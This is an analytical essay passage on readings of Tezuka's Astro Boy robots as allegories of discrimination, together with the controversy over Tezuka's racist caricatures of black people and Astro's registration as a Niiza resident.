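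Tezuka also wrote about discrimination in general. *MESSAGE FOR EARTH*, on his official site, quotes his book *Save Our Mother Earth*, in which he says that this is no time for people to discriminate against one another. He adds that such a long history of prejudice is very hard to erase, and that people may have to proceed one step at a time. The quoted remarks do not mention robots. Tezuka Productions' own commentary brings in Astro, whom humans distrust whenever something goes wrong, although he always fights for their welfare. The company compares this with distrusting foreigners, adults or children, and even with refusing to befriend someone who lacks the latest game. The comparison fits Inspector Tawashi, but it is broad enough to cover almost any slight, including some far less serious than being sent to the scrapyard.

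### Occupied Japan

Benzon turns Tezuka's anecdote into an allegory, in which the robots are proxies for the Japanese and the humans for the occupying forces. The "subaltern" of his title is someone under another's rule. Astro is the most powerful robot ever built, yet he cheerfully obeys Ochanomizu and his teacher, Mr. Mustachio, and has to put up with bullies because he may not hit back. (The constitution that Japan adopted under the Occupation renounced war, which would suit this reading, though Benzon does not make the comparison.)

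The dates support his argument up to a point. Astro first appeared during the Occupation and got his own series in April 1952, the month it ended. Tezuka's life also supports it. He hated the war but expected Japan to win it, and near the end he drew an unpublished comic in which Japanese and American cartoon characters fought each other. After the war, he felt that his government had deceived him.

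Benzon infers that Tezuka must have been deeply ambivalent about the Occupation, and is open about how much of this is conjecture. He also wonders whether adults read the series from the start, perhaps as a parable about Japan's place in the world. His evidence for adult readers is a 1964 newspaper advertisement, published twelve years after the Occupation ended, with testimonials from a novelist, a professor and a sumo wrestler.

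The earliest story fits the allegory badly. In *Ambassador Atom*, which Tezuka drew during the Occupation, the people of Earth take in refugees from a destroyed planet who look just like them except for their bigger ears. Food runs short and the two peoples fight. Astro can make peace because he belongs to neither side, and half of each people leaves to look for another planet. Tanaka observes that this theme of two races in conflict later developed into the conflict between humans and robots. The stories about a robot underclass came mainly after the Occupation.

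Many of the humans who mistreat robots are Japanese, including Tenma and Tawashi. If humans stand for Americans, Ochanomizu, who runs a Japanese ministry, has to stand for a kindly American. An allegory can use a Japanese character this way, but nothing in the plots requires that reading.

A reader of Benzon's essay objected that Japan had been an empire, and asked how a country that had subjected other peoples could be the subaltern. Benzon partly anticipates this objection. Robots hold their low position because humans made them to serve, so they have no lost war to answer for. He suggests that this freed Tezuka's stories from historical entanglements, though he grants that a critic might call it an evasion. This is a plausible reason for Tezuka to have chosen robots, but it removes the war and defeat that would have tied them to Japan in particular. Without that link, a strong being who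 lives under someone else's law could represent many peoples.

### Racism in the United States

*Astro Boy as role model*, published in the *Los Angeles Times* when a film version opened in 2009, quotes Schodt as saying that some of the stories address racial discrimination in the United States and others address discrimination within Japan. He does not name the stories there.

"The Tragedy of Bailey", in which a civil-rights activist's campaign for robots in America ends horribly for Bailey, is the obvious candidate for the first group. The chapter began in June 1968, two months after the murder of Martin Luther King Jr. Tezuka was drawing for a daily newspaper, so he could respond to events, and he had already sent Astro to Vietnam in the same serial. This is good circumstantial evidence that he had American racism in mind, though not that he based Bailey on King. TV Tropes describes the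 activist as Japanese-American, so Tezuka may have been thinking of more than one minority.

"Atlas", from March 1956, deals with race openly. According to Astro Boy Wiki's *Atlas*, its villain is Dr. Ram, a black-skinned Latin American who wants revenge on the white and Asian people who treated his people like slaves. His mother's masters beat her to death. Ram built Atlas, the robot with the Omega Factor. Atlas tries to direct a lava flow at a village shelter, and Ram sends him, disguised as Astro, to rob the robot bank. In the end Atlas declares he has had enough of being Ram's slave and fatally injures him.

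Robots cannot simply stand for black people in this story, because the robot's master is a black man. Tezuka seems to be comparing two kinds of slavery, and the victim of one practises the other. Tezuka also counts Asians among the oppressors, which is more self-critical than anything in the Occupation reading. But the man with the racial grievance is also a murderous villain, and he dies believing he brought his fate on himself.

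The television episode "Cape Town Lullaby" is harder to interpret, partly because its summaries disagree. TVEpGuides' *Cape Town Lullaby* lists it as episode 77, broadcast on 4 July 1964, and describes a boy called Looks who is deeply attached to the robot that brought him up. When another robot destroys it, he comes to hate all robots and forms an organisation, Black Looks, to oppress them. In the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*'s version, a man incites attacks on robots because he believes they murdered his mother, unaware that she was a robot and that humans killed her. The summaries are consistent only if the episode guide describes what he believes and the encyclopedia describes what happened.

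If the encyclopedia is right, his hatred depends on mistakes about who killed his mother and what she was. The title points to South Africa, then under apartheid, rather than to the United States. A white child there might well love the black servant who raised him and grow up to despise her people, though the same could happen in the American South. The episode aired two days after President Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act, but it must have been made before the signing, so the date is little evidence of a connection.

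American viewers saw less of this material. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the makers of the English dub that opened in New York in 1963 cut most scenes showing violence or racial minorities.

Any reading of the stories as being about race must also account for the differences between robots and humans. *ASTRO BOY (1963-65)* (2025), a blog essay on the television series, calls robots the "ultimate marginalized group" because, unlike members of a despised race or religion, they are not human. Racists invent differences in kind or exaggerate small ones, whereas Astro's strength is a real danger to his classmates. Someone who took the allegory literally might conclude that minorities are dangerous too. The essay answers that Tezuka's robots feel everything that humans feel and are therefore essentially human. That is a good reason to give them rights, but it does not make them less dangerous.

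### Discrimination within Japan

Schodt's remark about Japan is harder to test because it doesn't specify a group. Tanaka suggests war orphans. Japan still had many in 1951, living on the margins of society, and Tanaka thinks Astro evoked them because he too loses his parent and has to earn acceptance by being useful to the community. This reading explains details that the others do not, such as the guardian and the parents who arrive after the child. It explains less about the other robots, since Mr. Colt's holiday and President Rag's campaign are about work, and demanding employers are not an orphan's main problem.

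Tanaka also argues that the conflicts in the series usually set immoral adults against innocent children, not one race or nation against another. Benzon similarly says that children could read the stories as parables about a world run by adults. Many of the boys who bought *Shōnen* probably did read them that way, whatever Tezuka intended.

In *マンガにおけるロボットのステレオタイプ* ("Stereotypes of Robots in Manga"), a conference abstract from Nagoya University, Sun interprets the robots as a metaphor for other ethnic peoples. Sun compares them with the robots of Japanese fiction before and during the war, and concludes that the gentle, harmless robot is a legacy of imperial Japan, which promoted an ideal of different races prospering together. In this reading the humans represent the Japanese, the reverse of Benzon's allegory.

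Sun's reading takes account of the empire, which Benzon's reader found missing. It also makes Astro's good nature look less innocent, since a strong subject who is always glad to help would serve an empire well. But Sun does not connect any particular story with a particular people.

The stories may describe discrimination against Koreans, the largest ethnic minority in Japan. Koreans who had stayed in Japan after colonial rule lost their Japanese nationality on 28 April 1952, the day the Occupation ended, and had to register as foreigners. Tezuka's robots are also listed on a registry, and they need permission to go abroad. The resemblance is suggestive, but it isn't evidence of what Tezuka meant. The date that supports Benzon's reading supports this one equally, so it is no reason to prefer either.

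In *Sayonara to Stereotypes?*, an article by the journalist Brian Covert, the anthropologist John G. Russell says that Japan must confront its racism against ethnic Koreans, Chinese, the indigenous Ainu, Okinawans and the burakumin, a caste minority. He is talking about Japanese society, though, not Tezuka's robots. His subject is how Japanese artists, including Tezuka, draw black people, and he criticises Tezuka for it.

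### Racial caricature in the same manga

Covert's *The Tezuka Controversy* describes the campaign behind that criticism. In 1988 the Osaka teacher Kimiko Arita, her husband Toshiji and their son Hajime founded the Association to Stop Racism Against Blacks. They first protested toys and company logos, then found the same stereotypes in manga, and were surprised that Tezuka had drawn some of the most offensive ones. The images showed black people with huge lips, unfocused eyes and animal-like features, often as cannibals or servants of whites. *Astro Boy* was among the works they objected to.

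Covert reports in *Manga, Racism & Tezuka*, part 1, that the association began writing to publishers and to Tezuka Productions in September 1990. Two faculty members at Northern Kentucky University opened an American branch in 1991 and started a letter-writing campaign to get the companies to stop selling the comics. One of them said more than 200 organisations supported the campaign.

The specific scenes Covert describes come from Tezuka's other works, so his articles establish more about Tezuka in general than about *Astro Boy*. Two other sources discuss *Astro Boy* itself. *Indians in Astro Boy* (2008) discusses a 1964 television episode that resembles "Atlas", with a conquered people, a super-robot and a volcano, and finds racist features in its main villain. In The Slings and Arrows' short checklist for volume 7, which contains Bailey's story, the entry for a positive portrayal of minorities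 is "no".

The publishers refused to withdraw anything. They denied that Tezuka had discriminated on purpose and proposed inserting a slip of paper in his books. An early version of the slip, which Covert quotes in *Educators, Activists Target Stereotyped Comics*, called the drawings "inappropriate" for as long as people found them offensive.

The notice in the English edition of *Astro Boy* does not go that far. In *The wayback machine*, Welsh (2007) reprints it from the second volume, published in 2002, and admires its frankness. Tezuka Productions and Dark Horse say that they must not ignore the feelings of people whom the drawings insult, but that Tezuka never meant to contribute to discrimination and that altering a dead man's work would violate his rights. They say they are presenting the work as he created it, without changes. This claim is odd because Tezuka redrew pages for later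 editions. Covert also reports that someone had already edited the black characters out of a video version of *Jungle Emperor*, another of the disputed works.

According to Covert's *Manga, Racism & Tezuka*, part 2, Arita's group complained that the slip of paper would confuse readers because it did not identify which images were racist.

Takayuki Matsutani, the president of Tezuka Productions, defended Tezuka's drawings of black characters by saying that exaggeration is the basis of cartooning and that Tezuka drew even his own nose several times too large. But the big nose makes Tezuka recognisable in his self-portraits, while the black characters are hard to tell apart because he gave one after another the same lips and eyes.

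Tezuka's defenders also argued that he meant no harm. In October 1990 the manga artist Shotaro Ishinomori, a protégé of Tezuka's, said that Tezuka hated discrimination, and a spokesman for the publisher Kodansha blamed the stereotypes on the influence of white culture after the war. Russell replied that Tezuka "could not plead ignorance". In 1965, executives of the American network NBC reportedly persuaded him to alter black characters for American viewers, yet he kept the stereotypes for Japanese readers. Covert describes a comic scene that Tezuka later drew about the meeting, in which the executives suggest handsome, clever black characters and ugly white villains, and the cartoonist decides against it.

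Good intentions may explain Tezuka's early drawings, but they are a limited defence of Bailey's story, which he drew in 1968, apparently some three years after learning of the complaints. Kodansha also compared his work with Toson Shimazaki's novel *The Broken Commandment*, which shops still sold with an explanatory note despite its offensive expressions about burakumin. The comparison is not very close, because the novel's hero is himself a burakumin and its subject is the prejudice against him.

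The caricatures do not refute Schodt, since a man can sincerely oppose discrimination and still draw a group of people in a degrading way. But they make it doubtful that Tezuka had thought through a comparison between robots and black people, because he took care to make Astro, Kino and Maria individuals and did not take the same care with the black humans in the drawings the association protested against.

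### A resident of Niiza

On 7 April 2003, Astro's birthday in the story, the city of Niiza, near Tokyo, registered him as a resident. *Hakumon ちゅうおう* (2003), a Chuo University magazine, described that year as an "Atom year", with many events about him. The University of Texas at Austin's *Astro Boy (TetsuwanAtomu)* calls the honour citizenship, but a Japanese city can only register residents, and the national government decides nationality. The same page says that Astro became an official Japanese envoy for overseas safety in 2007. In the stories, however, he may not go abroad without permission.

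Robertson, who compared Tezuka's robot laws with Asimov's, argued in 2014 that Japan's welcome for robots should be compared with its treatment of people. Surveys suggested that Japanese citizens were more comfortable sharing their homes and workplaces with robots than with foreign carers and migrant workers. Some roboticists and politicians wanted to give robots citizenship, while the state had a poor record on the rights of ethnic minorities and of foreign residents whose families had lived in Japan for generations. Robots might therefore gain civil status before these people did.

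When the city of Niiza registered Astro Boy as a resident in 2003, a Korean citizen born there could not have had an ordinary resident's certificate, because Japanese law kept foreign nationals off the resident register until 2012.

Astro's registration took nothing away from that person, and it gave Astro no vote or pension. Robertson's argument is stronger on policy, because a government that counts on robots to do the work of an ageing population has less reason to admit foreign workers or treat them well. The same issue arose again in 2017, when a chatbot called Mirai, programmed to be a seven-year-old boy, gained official residence. The World Economic Forum's *This AI has officially been granted residence* (2017) moved on to the question of what rights artificial beings should have. Robertson was more concerned about the humans still waiting for their rights. Their position is closer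 to that of the robots in Tezuka's stories than Astro's position in Niiza is.
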